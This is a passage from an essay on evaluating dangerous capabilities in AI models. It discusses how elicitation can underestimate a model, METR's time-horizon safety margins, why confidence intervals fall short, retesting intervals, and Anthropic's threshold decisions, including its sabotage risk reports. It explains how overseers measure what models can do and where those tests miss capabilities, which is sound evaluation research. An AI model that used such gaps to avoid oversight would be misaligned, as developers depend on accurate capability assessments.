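Suppose the initial chance that a model is capable is 50%, including 5 percentage points for the possibility that it can succeed only by a route that none of the planned methods would find. Even if every other capable model would pass and every incapable one would fail, a model that failed every test would still have a 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%, chance of being capable. More tests by the same methods can't reduce that chance.

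Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and if they demanded proof that no approach could get it to do a dangerous task, they would have to treat every model as dangerous. A more useful claim is that the model can't do the task by any approach that the relevant people are likely to find and afford before the next test. METR (2024) includes a version of this standard in an example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI systems. Under that protocol, elicitation isn't good enough if another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test tasks.

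To account for the remaining doubt, the protocol adjusts the measured score by a safety margin for later improvements before comparing it with a safety threshold. A margin in percentage points would work badly for the strategy gap. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on one group of hacking tests rose from 0.02 to 0.71 when it went from answering immediately to using the Naptime system, and no reasonable margin around 0.02 would have covered that increase.

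Margins work better on a scale of task length. METR's protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, starting at one to four minutes, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. It averages the model's success rate at each level, adds the averages to get *L*, and converts the total to a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Adding one level as a safety margin multiplies the horizon by four, to about 6.8 hours. If the developer's threshold is eight hours, the model is still below it, but not by much.

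Past gains are the best guide available to how big the margin should be, and they can be large. On AISI's hacking puzzles, a higher token limit lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, without any new approach. METR has outlined research that could help evaluators choose a margin for later improvements to agents. For tests based on human demonstrations, evaluators lack a figure for how much models gain when they switch from the demonstrated approach to their own best one.

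A confidence interval can't replace this margin. Under METR's protocol, evaluators who need to be 95% sure that a score is below a threshold must repeat the tasks until the whole interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from chance, but even 100 repeats of the same imitation test wouldn't correct a score that is too low because the model was trained on demonstrations.

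In 2024, METR was willing to say that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk above 0.1%. That helps little with the best models of 2026, whose horizons on AISI's puzzles are well over an hour. As models approach a dangerous level, evaluators have less room for a safety margin, so errors in elicitation matter more. Similarly, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says that weak elicitation is fine if the developer will be doing the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold.

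Repeat testing limits how long a mistaken conclusion can last. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. Anthropic's *Reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes retesting its most capable model every three months to account for gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic later rewrote the policy and changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, calls the new commitment weaker, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that the three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

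Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive for the problem with human demonstrations, because two careful evaluations a year that try new approaches would be more informative than four that repeat the same imitation test. But a longer interval also gives outsiders more time to find an approach that the evaluators missed. A developer could retest on a fixed schedule and also whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold or training method. None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights.

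Anthropic's decisions show how the argument changes as a model's margin below a risk threshold shrinks. In 2025, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far below" a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to release it with ordinary protections, but warned that future models would soon be near or over it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised not to rely solely on its existing assessments and to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable frontier models. It then released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, which it described as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", one of its categories of chemical and biological risk.

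A developer that treats a model as capable no longer has to show that nobody could bring out that skill. However, safeguards may then block some legitimate work even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer also still needs elicitation to show that the model hasn't reached a more dangerous level that would require stronger safeguards.
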